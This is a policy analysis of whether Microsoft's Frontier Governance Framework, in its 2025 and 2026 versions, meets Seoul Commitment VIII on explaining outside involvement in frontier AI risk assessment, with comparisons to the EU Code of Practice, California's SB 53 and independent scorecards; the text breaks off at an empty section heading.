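# Microsoft's Seoul commitment to explain how outsiders take part in assessing frontier AI risk

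## What the commitment asks and how to test it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises, numbered I to VIII, about how companies handle severe risks from their most capable AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed initially. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Microsoft among them, alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models.

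In Commitment VIII, the last of the eight, each signatory promises to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models' risks and in checking the document that governs those risks. The promise is modest because it doesn't require a company to involve outsiders, though it is easy to misread as if it did.

### A voluntary promise with a deadline

The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks to show that they had kept the commitments. A safety framework explains how a company assesses and manages severe risks. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) that month and revised it a year later.

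The pledges have no legal force, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants in AI Safety* (2024) pointed out the week after the summit. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the "voluntary commitment" in the UK government's release but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in the same release that the industry must keep adapting its policies to science and to what society expects, but he did not mention outside assessors. No regulator or court will rule on Microsoft's performance, so readers have to judge it from what the company has published.

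Commitment VIII does not specify where the explanation should appear. The safety framework is the first place to look, since the companies promised to demonstrate their compliance through it. An explanation in a report on a particular model or a company-wide transparency report should also earn credit, but less if the reader has to piece it together from several documents, none of which mentions the commitment.

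The signatories also wrote that their approaches to all eight commitments might evolve, and that in that case they would provide "transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". If a company revises its framework and drops a passage about outside reviewers, it is therefore committed to explaining why publicly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve providers against 65 criteria, found that some providers appeared to have weakened commitments over time without explanation.

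### The sentence taken apart

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the full wording. In Commitment VIII, each company promises to "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing "the risks of their AI models and systems", "the adequacy of their safety framework", and "their adherence to that framework".

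The drafters did not define adequacy or adherence, but Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) draw a usable distinction between them in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They first ask whether a framework would, "if adhered to, keep risks to an acceptable level", and treat whether the company will adhere to it as a separate question. Adequacy, then, is whether the safety framework would keep severe risks acceptable if the company followed it, and adherence is whether the company does follow it.

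A company could follow a weak framework exactly, or write an excellent one and skip half the tests in it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between "compliance reviews" and "adequacy reviews", but its adequacy reviews also cover how a company implements its framework. The narrower definition of adequacy, which leaves out implementation, is more useful for checking a text because it keeps all questions about conduct under compliance.

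An outsider also needs different things for each kind of assessment. To assess a model's risks, the assessor needs access to the model, preferably before release and without the safety filters that hide what it can do. Assessing adequacy requires much less. A professor can do much of it using the published framework, provided the company has explained why it set its thresholds where it did. Adherence is the hardest to assess because the evidence is inside the company. Homewood and colleagues list internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and codebases among the sources a reviewer might use. They also describe an information gap between the people who implement a framework and nearly everyone else, including many of the company's own employees.

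So a company may well welcome outsiders for one kind of assessment and exclude them from another. Readers can't tell from a sentence such as "we work closely with external experts" which kind the experts took part in, and Commitment VIII covers all three kinds.

The drafters gave four examples of outsiders, "governments, civil society, academics, and the public". The words "such as" before them leave the list open, which is necessary because much of the likely work would fall to organisations that fit none of the four. Homewood and colleagues consider the big accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research as possible compliance reviewers.

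Two details in the surrounding text make the commitment stricter. The document defines "AI models or systems" as frontier ones only, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, so outside testing of a smaller product does not count. Commitment VII, the general duty of public transparency, lets companies withhold details that would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit, but Commitment VIII contains no such exception. One could argue that the exception carries over because both commitments belong to the same group of promises about transparency. Even then, it would rarely justify withholding how outsiders take part, since a company can disclose that an outside laboratory tests whether its models can help with biological weapons without disclosing the test questions.

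### "How, if at all"

The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that outsiders take no part. Without them, the sentence would presuppose that outsiders do, and a company would only have to describe the arrangements. Read literally, the commitment is a duty to explain. A company complies if it states plainly that no outsider assesses its models, its framework or its conduct, but not if it leaves the matter out, even if it runs a large programme of outside testing.

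*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post written when the commitments came out, describes this one as a commitment "to explain whether something is happening rather than do the thing". Its author scored companies on both from memory, and described the scoring as rough. The post says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had "gestured at" involving outsiders, but that "none explicitly" explained it. If that was right, Commitment VIII required something new of every signatory, including those with the best record of involving outsiders.

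The stronger reading is that companies should actually involve outsiders. Wilhelm (2025) adopts it in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writing that external actors "should be engaged" in assessing the risks, the company's plans and its follow-through. But he gives the reading only one sentence in a short overview, doesn't argue for it, and omits the commitment's phrase "if at all" from his paraphrase.

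The rest of the document still provides a case for it. Under Commitment I, risk assessments should take account of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or the company's home government, which for Microsoft is the US government. Under Commitment II, companies should set their risk thresholds "with input from trusted actors". In the preamble, the signatories separately affirm a set of current best practices, including external red-teaming, in which people from outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Lee Jong Ho, the science minister of South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, expressed a similar hope in the UK government's release. He said he hoped companies would continue "dialogues with governments, academia, and civil society", which is close to the list in Commitment VIII.

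Yet the same passages count against reading a duty of involvement into Commitment VIII itself. The drafters called for outside participation in other paragraphs but worded this one differently, and they placed it under an outcome about being "appropriately transparent to external actors", which concerns what outsiders get to know. The support for involvement is also uneven. The document contains a fairly direct call for outside involvement on the risks of models, but only the input on thresholds bears on the adequacy of the framework. There is no call for outside assessment of adherence. Commitment VI refers to internal accountability, and the closest thing to an outside check is the promise in Commitment VII to share more detailed information with trusted actors.

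The literal reading therefore better describes what Microsoft signed. It is less lenient than it looks. A company could keep Commitment VIII by saying that no outsiders help assess the risks of its models, but it would be admitting that it neglects external red-teaming, a practice it had affirmed a few paragraphs earlier. A plain account of who tests what was also useful in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from the month before on four major developers that had agreed, at the previous summit, to open their systems to testing before release. Three had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

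### Fifteen cells

The table below has a column for each of the three kinds of assessment and a row for each of the four example groups, plus a fifth row for everyone else. Each of the fifteen cells holds an invented example of outside involvement that would belong there.

| | Risks of models and systems | Adequacy of the framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | A state institute tests a model before release | A ministry comments on the risk thresholds | Officials inspect the records of past assessments |
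| Civil society | A campaign group probes a model with access that the company grants | A non-profit reviews a draft of the framework | A watchdog compares release decisions with the framework |
| Academics | University biologists measure how far a model helps a novice | Scholars referee the reasoning behind the thresholds | A research team follows one release from start to finish |
| The public | Users report dangerous outputs, and the company weighs them in its assessment | Anyone may comment on a draft | A citizens' panel hears evidence on the company's conduct |
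| Other third parties | A hired evaluation firm runs capability tests | An industry body critiques the framework | An accounting firm reviews compliance each year |

Some of these are more far-fetched than others. Companies do not run citizens' panels on adherence, so a blank there would be unsurprising. The adherence column as a whole is still reasonable, because Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025 Anthropic and G42, both Seoul signatories, had committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. The last row also needs some care because it covers both hired evaluators, including non-profits working under an agreement with the company, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. An industry body is external in that it is a separate organisation, but one whose members are AI developers is a weak check on any of them.

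A reader tests a company's text by giving each cell one of three marks. The examples in the next table are also invented, and all are for the cell on academics and the risks of models.

| Mark | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | The company identifies the outsiders, at least by kind, and what they assess, and describes how or when they do it | "Before each release, a university biosecurity laboratory tests the model and sends us its findings." |
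| Mentioned in general terms | The company connects the group with this kind of assessment but leaves out how it works | "We draw on academic expertise when we evaluate our models." |
| Not mentioned | The company writes nothing about this group's part in this kind of assessment | "Our safety team evaluates every model before release." |

A three-mark scale is coarse, but it is enough to record what matters most for a promise to explain, which is whether an explanation exists and whether it has any content. Alaga and colleagues use six grades, from A to F, but concede that graders may struggle to tell them apart and that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively.

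The following rules apply to borderline passages. An express denial, such as "no academic has reviewed this framework", counts as specified because it fully answers "if at all". A hedge such as "we may consult academics where appropriate" gets the middle mark at most. If a company refers only to "external experts", the passage goes in the last row, because the reader cannot tell whether they are professors or contractors. One-way communication, such as publishing the framework or sending a government a summary of test results, gets no credit because it informs outsiders without giving them a part in the assessment.

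A company also does not need fifteen good marks. The four groups are examples, so a company does not break its promise by leaving out the public. But it promised to explain all three kinds of assessment, so it must cover every column, though not every row. A total score could hide a gap, because a company could earn five marks for risks and none for adherence.

On the literal reading, a company keeps Commitment VIII if every column contains at least one cell marked "specified", whether the passage describes an arrangement or denies that one exists. A column with only general terms is a partial failure, because the promise was to explain *how*. If a whole column is blank, the company has not explained that part at all. The stronger reading requires every column to contain a specified arrangement in which outsiders actually take part, so a denial does not count. The text alone cannot show whether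 a company meets this requirement because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions, published documents do not reveal whether a company puts its commitments into practice.

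## Checking Microsoft's framework against the commitment

Microsoft says on the first page of its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the document grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But neither version of the framework goes through the eight commitments one by one or has a section on outside assessors. The passages about outside assessors are scattered through the company's account of how it handles a model.

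### How a model passes through the framework

Under the February 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft first screens a model with a leading indicator assessment, which uses benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. The screening covers any model that a Microsoft team is optimising for frontier performance, and any model whose pre-training took more than 10^26 computing operations. If a model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it in more depth and rates it low, medium, high or critical on each tracked capability. The tracked capabilities are offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After a high or critical rating, Microsoft adds safeguards and tests again until the rating falls to medium or below. If it can't lower the rating that far, it pauses development and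 deployment. The Executive Officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release the model.

Outsiders could take part in any of these steps, in the earlier choice of which capabilities to track, or in a later check on whether Microsoft followed its own process. The 2025 version gives them no part in the screening or the release decision. The screening matters because a model that shows no frontier abilities never reaches the stage at which Microsoft might invite an outside evaluator.

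### Outsiders in the first version

Microsoft first mentions outsiders when it explains how it chose its list of capabilities to track, saying it benefited from "the advice of both internal and external experts." It calls their contribution advice, so the company presumably made the final decision. It doesn't disclose who the experts were, or whether they also saw the thresholds that separate a medium rating from a high one. The choice of capabilities matters because careful testing cannot make up for a danger missing from the list. The 2025 list left out loss of control and harmful manipulation, and Microsoft added both a year later.

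The most relevant passage for Commitment VIII is one sentence about the deeper capability assessment. In it, Microsoft says that evaluations involve, "as appropriate", qualified external actors who meet security standards, including specialists in the field concerned. This wording would still be accurate if Microsoft never found outside help appropriate. Microsoft does not identify who decides when it is appropriate, or explain whether the outsiders run their own tests or comment on the company's, whether they finish before release, or whether anyone publishes their findings.

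Other companies hedge too, but some give more detail. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, says when the company will involve third parties. If OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with them "when available and feasible". The internal group that reviews the evidence may also ask for independent expert opinions.

For models with a high rating, Microsoft may also use third parties "where appropriate" in security red-teaming, in which people imitate attackers who want to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Microsoft again doesn't say who decides whether third parties are appropriate.

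Once a model is released, employees, customers and external parties can report concerns about its performance, including serious incidents. This is the only way outsiders can take part without an invitation. Microsoft decides what to do with each report, and doesn't say where to send one or whether it can change a model's rating. The company also describes unfinished work on studying models in use and checking whether safeguards work, with outside expertise "where appropriate". It may give groups of trusted users early access to a model with novel capabilities, but it picks the groups and doesn't describe what they report back.

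In the last passage, Microsoft promises in general terms to expand collaboration with government, industry and civil society, including through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The collaboration is meant to solve pressing problems in AI risk management, above all the lack of good methods for assessing risk. Microsoft adds that it values learning from experts outside AI, such as chemists, biologists and measurement scientists. These statements are about the field as a whole. The framework gives governments and civil society no role in assessing Microsoft's own models or the framework itself, and it mentions academia only as a place where people research speculative capabilities that the framework does not cover.

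### The fifteen cells in February 2025

| | Risks of models and systems | Adequacy of the framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Civil society | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Academics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The public | Mentioned in general terms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
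| Other third parties | Mentioned in general terms | Mentioned in general terms | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's framework specifies none of the 15 cells, addresses three in general terms and does not mention the other twelve. On a literal reading of Commitment VIII, it therefore fails in every column. It partly covers risks and adequacy but does not cover adherence at all.

Some of these marks are open to dispute. The public gets a middle mark because the reporting channel is a real way to alert Microsoft to a danger, but not a higher one because Microsoft does not connect the reports with its assessment of a model's risk. The middle mark for adequacy rests on the experts who advised on the list of capabilities. They advised while Microsoft was still writing the framework, so a strict marker could object that they never assessed the finished version. I would still count their advice, because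 the choice of which dangers to watch does much to determine whether a framework is adequate.

The promise of collaboration is the hardest passage to classify. A generous marker might accept it for both governments and civil society, under both risks and adequacy. That would raise the number of middle marks from three to seven, but still no cell would count as specified, and adherence would have no marks.

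### Whether an outsider can check adherence

Microsoft oversees the framework through what it calls "independent internal audit and board oversight". The internal auditors work for the company, though they may be independent of the team that builds a model, and the board is part of the company's own governance. The Executive Officers, who approve releases, also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in good faith. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates to Microsoft's practices.

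Microsoft has one reporting channel for employees, who can raise concerns about the framework and its implementation, and another for customers and other outsiders, for whom it mentions only concerns about how a model performs. The framework describes no channel for an outsider to report a suspicion that the company skipped a required assessment.

Two other passages come close to meeting the test. If a hired red team stole a model's weights, that would show that Microsoft's security fell short of its own standard, which for high-rated models is protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. But the team's task is to break in, not to compare the company's conduct with its framework. Microsoft also promises to publish each model's risk classification and information about the relevant evaluations. A reader could use that to notice a missing report, but not to find out whether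 Microsoft ran its screening every six months or how hard it tried to draw out a model's full abilities. Publication doesn't count under the test in any case.

Microsoft could have used more definite wording, as Anthropic and G42 did when they promised outside reviews. In the passages that METR quotes, both companies set a roughly yearly schedule. A similar sentence from Microsoft would have filled a cell in one of the two weaker columns.

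### What the revision of February 2026 changed

The revised framework describes outside evaluation more fully. Microsoft now writes that it has qualified third parties evaluate models in ways that suit each model's risk profile. They sometimes test the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send it requests, and sometimes review tests that Microsoft has run. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outsiders. "Where applicable", Microsoft discloses how and to what extent third parties take part.

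This moves the cell for other third parties and the risks of models from "mentioned in general terms" to "specified". Microsoft now identifies the kind of outsider, what they examine, two ways they work and who makes the decision. It only narrowly earns the mark, because it still gives no names, no schedule and no rule for when the internal experts must say yes. It also applies the word "independent" to its own staff and sets no equivalent condition for the third parties. The two kinds of work differ greatly in value. An evaluator with API access can try things Microsoft didn't think of, while a reviewer of internal tests depends on what the company chose to run. However, Microsoft doesn't specify whether the evaluator gets a version without the safety filters.

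Outside experts also gain some influence over what Microsoft looks for. The company consults them when it searches for new risks, and their input informs its risk models, which set out who might misuse a model, how, and what would stand in the way. Microsoft uses these risk models to choose its deeper tests and to rule out some scenarios during the first screening, so outsiders now have an indirect part in a stage where they previously had none. The adequacy cell still stays in the middle, because Microsoft does not explain who the experts are or what happens when they disagree with it, and because helping to model a threat is a narrower role than judging whether the whole framework is good enough.

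The public's cell was harder to decide. Microsoft now describes what follows when it or others identify a serious incident, including an investigation and a later review that may change its policies. That is better than the 2025 text, in which Microsoft promised only to apply mitigations as appropriate. But Microsoft still doesn't identify the channel, and it describes the investigation only for serious or critical incidents, so I left the cell's rating unchanged. A higher rating would not change the result for its column, which already has a specified cell.

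The revised framework doesn't change the finding on adherence. A third party who reviews internal testing could arguably see whether Microsoft had done the tests it promised, but the company places that review under capability evaluation, which is meant to establish whether a model has a dangerous ability. A reviewer could determine that without learning whether Microsoft had secured the weights properly or paused when it should have. The revised framework also refers to a catalogue of standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, with which Microsoft's products have certified compliance. That certification can involve outside auditors, but they check products against those standards, not against the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

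The new count is therefore one cell specified, two described in general terms and twelve not mentioned. The risks column passes the literal test, the adequacy column still partly fails, and the adherence column is still blank.

One change, however, gives outsiders fewer guaranteed occasions to take part. Their main role is in the deeper capability assessment, which Microsoft promised in 2025 to repeat at least every six months. Microsoft now repeats the assessment only after a material change to a deployed model's risk profile, such as letting users fine-tune the model.

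The change log in the revised version lists the new schedule and attributes it to "emerging industry standards". It does not list the new sentences on third parties, which presumably fall under its last entry, which covers other edits "for clarity and transparency". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that without change logs and reasons for the changes, outside observers can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening. The unlisted edit was an improvement, so omitting it did little harm, but a reader who relied on the log would miss the change most relevant to Commitment VIII.

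### The laws behind the new sentences

Microsoft says it revised the framework following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It doesn't match them to particular sentences, so any match has to rest on wording and timing. New York's act appears only in the framework's change log and in a list of laws that determine which models Microsoft screens, and neither passage connects it with outside evaluation. The EU code and SB 53 both contain wording close to the new sentences.

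| New in February 2026 | Closest provision | What the provision asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties conduct capability evaluations | EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Evaluation by independent outsiders, with two exceptions |
| They use API access or review internal tests | SB 53, contents of the framework | A description of the developer's approach to using third parties |
| Internal experts independent of the developers decide | EU Code, Measure 8.1 | Clear responsibility for risk; one accepted arrangement separates risk monitoring from product development |
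| Microsoft discloses third-party involvement | SB 53, transparency report | A summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved |
| External experts inform risk models | EU Code, Measures 3.1 and 3.3 | Risk modelling; expert interviews are one suggested source of information |

The disclosure sentence is the clearest case. METR quotes the clause of SB 53 under which a large developer must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" when it releases a frontier model. Microsoft's new sentence uses nearly the same words. The act entered into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*, a month before the revision came out. "Where applicable" may mean only that Microsoft will disclose this information when a law such as SB 53 requires it.

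SB 53 does not oblige a developer to use outside evaluators. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the duty as summarising the extent of their involvement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds "(if any)". The "if at all" in Commitment VIII leaves companies much the same choice. Another clause of the act, which METR quotes, requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards against them. Part of what Microsoft promised voluntarily in Seoul is therefore now a legal duty for companies that the act covers. On safeguards, however, Microsoft's description still consists mainly of the hedged sentences from 2025 about red-teaming and usage studies.

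The EU Code requires more, but it is optional, and companies may comply with the EU AI Act by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Microsoft appears among the signatories in an excerpt of the European Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering, a secondary source. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. A company can skip the external testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already qualifies as a safe reference, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

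Microsoft's new text looks weak compared with these rules. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Evaluators should get adequate time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days in most cases, and access as appropriate to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Microsoft promises none of this in its framework. The Code also requires outsiders to *conduct* evaluations, so a review of Microsoft's own tests would probably not be enough.

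Samwald and colleagues also require a signatory's framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors, other than independent evaluations, influences the decision to go ahead with a model. In Microsoft's published text, the Executive Officers make that decision, and there is no mention of outside input. This doesn't prove a breach, because the full framework goes to the EU's AI Office and the Code allows companies to publish a summary. Much of the Code's reporting on external evaluators also goes to the AI Office, so it helps a regulator without explaining anything to the public.

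Neither text requires a company to let outsiders check its adherence. Like Commitment VIII, the Code refers to both "adequacy" and "adherence", and signatories must assess their framework on both counts at least once a year after a model reaches the market. But they carry out this assessment themselves, with external assurance "as appropriate". An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require them, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises it for lacking a robust requirement for third-party verification.

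## How the Seoul Tracker and other assessors judged Microsoft

In February 2025, the month the safety frameworks were due, the Midas Project (2025) published the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a report card on the sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, judged Microsoft on the first version of its framework.

### The Midas Project's verdicts

The Midas Project announced the overall results in a press release on 19 February. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments they had signed. The Midas Project also found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, and it mentioned OpenAI and Microsoft by name.

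The complaint about thresholds is the release's only finding about Microsoft. The tracker's entry for Microsoft should give its letter grade and any verdict on Commitment VIII, with the reason, but the entry would not open in October 2026. Readers can infer from the release that Microsoft's grade was no higher than B-, but they can't infer anything about Commitment VIII.

A secondary copy of the tracker's verdicts lists Microsoft as "Fulfilled", along with Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google and OpenAI. This agrees with the release, in which ten of the sixteen companies fell short, and none of the three named failures is among these six. But the count would also match if Microsoft had been listed by mistake in place of another signatory, so the copy is weaker evidence than the tracker itself.

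Even if the copy is accurate, it is unclear what "Fulfilled" covers. The Midas Project's release summarizes the Seoul promise as one to implement "red line" policies for evaluating risk, but it doesn't list the components the group checked. If they included explaining outsiders' role, the rating would contradict the passage-by-passage check of the 2025 framework, which found that the framework didn't properly explain any kind of outside assessment. There would be no contradiction if the components covered only the red lines and what follows from crossing them. The release's summary fits this second possibility better, but it is too short to settle the matter.

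### How a company can fulfil the promise and get a mediocre grade

"Fulfilled" means the components are present, while the letter grade also reflects their quality. Suppose a company writes that it will stop work on a model that gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon. It has set a threshold, so that component is present. But the threshold deserves a poor mark for quality, because no outsider could tell how much help is significant and the company's own evaluators might disagree about it.

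The results in the release show that the grades and the judgements of fulfilment can diverge. The six companies that fulfilled every component all got a B- or lower. Only six companies got an F, so at least four of the ten that fell short got a better grade. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline, and still fell short, so publishing a document was not enough to count as fulfilment.

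The grades were a useful addition to a debate that had mostly been about whether companies had safety plans at all. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the forum post from May 2024, complained that people noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had plans and other companies did not, but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them.

Grades for quality are also easier to dispute. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. They covered the written policies and, where he had evidence, how companies had implemented them. He also planned to update the tracker as companies changed their policies, so later versions may not show the verdicts of February 2025.

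### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, has published much more detail about Microsoft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study of twelve frameworks cited earlier, uses weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it and 25% if it gives limited information. Scores rise to 100% for an exemplary account. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm "we will".

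The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Microsoft got 18%, the same as Amazon. An appendix to the study puts Microsoft at 19%, so a one-point gap between companies means little. The totals are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Even so, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%.

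Microsoft's total is the average of its scores in four areas. It had the third-highest score for treating risks (28%) and the fourth-highest for governance (24%). It scored 13% for analysing and evaluating risks. Its 7% for identifying risks tied it with Cohere and Naver for last place.

These scores are for the February 2025 version of the framework, so some are probably out of date. Stelling and colleagues credit Microsoft with a promise to re-evaluate models at least every six months, which the company dropped in its 2026 revision. They name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis. In the revised version, Microsoft's risk models include the severity and likelihood of each scenario, which should raise its 7% score for identifying risks.

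### Low marks for involving outsiders

Several of the 65 criteria concern people outside the company. Microsoft did badly on all those in the table, though every other company also did badly on some of them.

| What the criterion asks for | Microsoft | Highest score among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| External audit and third-party review | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Third-party validation of risk models | 10% | 50% (Anthropic, G42 and xAI) |
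| Outsiders searching for unknown risks | 0% | 10% (Amazon) |
| Public consultation, or guidance from regulators, on how much risk is acceptable | 0% | 10% (Google DeepMind) |
| Outside vetting of how the company monitors its safeguards | 0% | 50% (OpenAI) |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports | 0% | 0% (all twelve) |

Stelling and colleagues explain the 10% for external audit by noting that Microsoft writes about "the value of learning" from outside but makes no concrete commitment to an audit. They appear to mean the passage on learning from experts outside AI. If so, even 10% is generous, since none of those experts would be checking Microsoft. The score is compatible with the blank column for adherence in the earlier check, because SaferAI gives 10% for merely acknowledging a practice and the earlier check gives no credit for that.

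Microsoft scored 50% on internal audit, the highest of the twelve companies, seven of which scored zero. Stelling and colleagues did not give it a higher score because it was unclear whether the auditors would review AI risks and controls or only check that staff had followed procedure. This internal audit score does not measure how outsiders take part.

Security is less clear-cut. According to Stelling and colleagues, only Anthropic and OpenAI refer to a process for outsiders to verify that security measures meet the required threshold. Microsoft may invite third parties to join its security red-teaming, which arguably deserves some credit. But it doesn't promise to invite any, and a failed break-in wouldn't show that its security meets a stated standard.

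Microsoft scored far better on disclosing information to outsiders. It got 90% for describing its governance structure (the highest score of the twelve), 75% for disclosing its risk assessments to the public and 64% for the transparency of its evaluation results. Microsoft also wrote in the 2025 framework that it gives outside developers who build on its models information about performance and suggests evaluations for them to run. None of this counts in the earlier test, because it all goes from the company to outsiders. Someone who looked only at Microsoft's transparency scores could easily conclude that it had done well on Commitment VIII.

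Stelling and colleagues argue that one company's commitment to outside audits is evidence against any objection from other companies that such audits are premature for a young industry. G42 and Anthropic promised yearly outside reviews, for which they scored 90% and 75% on external audit. But Stelling and colleagues disclose that the assessor, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework. They also acknowledge that companies away from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out. Anthropic's commitment is therefore the better evidence that Microsoft could have promised an outside review.

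### Where these standards exceed Commitment VIII

SaferAI rewards companies for involving outsiders, whereas Commitment VIII, read literally, only requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved. Three invented sentences about outside checks on adherence illustrate the difference. The scores in the last column are estimates based on SaferAI's published scale and its marks for real companies.

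| Sentence in a framework | Commitment VIII, read literally | SaferAI's criterion on external audit |
|---|---|---|
| "No outsider reviews whether we follow this framework." | Kept for adherence | 0% or 10% |
| "We may seek outside review of our compliance where appropriate." | Partly kept | Low, because the wording is discretionary |
| "An outside firm audits our compliance every year and reports to the board." | Kept for adherence | High |

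The two standards give opposite results for the first sentence. A company that wrote it would have told the public exactly what it promised to, but SaferAI would give it almost no credit. In this respect SaferAI's standard is closer to the stronger reading of the commitment, which requires outsiders to actually take part. Microsoft wrote nothing like the first or third sentence about adherence in 2025, so it does poorly by either standard.

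Some of SaferAI's criteria also go beyond the stronger reading. One is public consultation on how much risk is acceptable, which would give citizens a say in the company's goals as well as a part in an assessment. Another is a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, which would protect the evaluators' independence, a subject the commitment doesn't mention. A company could still usefully cover both in its explanation. If Microsoft disclosed whether its evaluators may publish their findings, readers could better judge how much the evaluations are worth.

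The criterion on external audit also combines kinds of assessment that Commitment VIII separates. OpenAI got 50% on it for outside validation of its security controls and outside stress-testing of its safeguards, though it didn't promise that anyone would audit its adherence to the framework. Anthropic's compliance reviews, by contrast, cover procedure but not whether the controls work. A middling score could therefore reflect outside assessment of either the controls or the company's adherence to its framework. Microsoft's 10% is easier to interpret because a serious commitment to either would have earned a higher score.

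The Midas Project's grades go beyond the commitment in another way, because they cover the quality of the whole policy. Its one published criticism of Microsoft is about thresholds. Commitment VIII doesn't require good thresholds, though clear ones would make it easier for outsiders to assess whether the policy is adequate.

SaferAI's scores don't fully measure quality either. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework describes a process and how firmly and fully it does so, but they can't tell whether the process is any good. They point out that a company could score well for promising third-party audits and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to do them properly.

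The choice of evidence also affects the results. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks and ignored model cards, the documents that companies publish about individual models. They put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. An explanation of outside testing in a Microsoft report on a particular model would have earned nothing from SaferAI, although it could count towards Commitment VIII.

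## Checking the text against what Microsoft has disclosed

Readers can check the framework's general phrases about third-party evaluators against Microsoft's other publications. For each case of outside involvement, they can ask who took part, which model or product those outsiders examined, whether the outsiders tested a tracked capability (such as help with biological weapons), what access they had, and whether anyone published the results.

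The question of whether outsiders tested the tracked capabilities rules out the most cases, because a company can truthfully report working with hundreds of outsiders even if none of them tested those capabilities.

### What Microsoft disclosed in 2025

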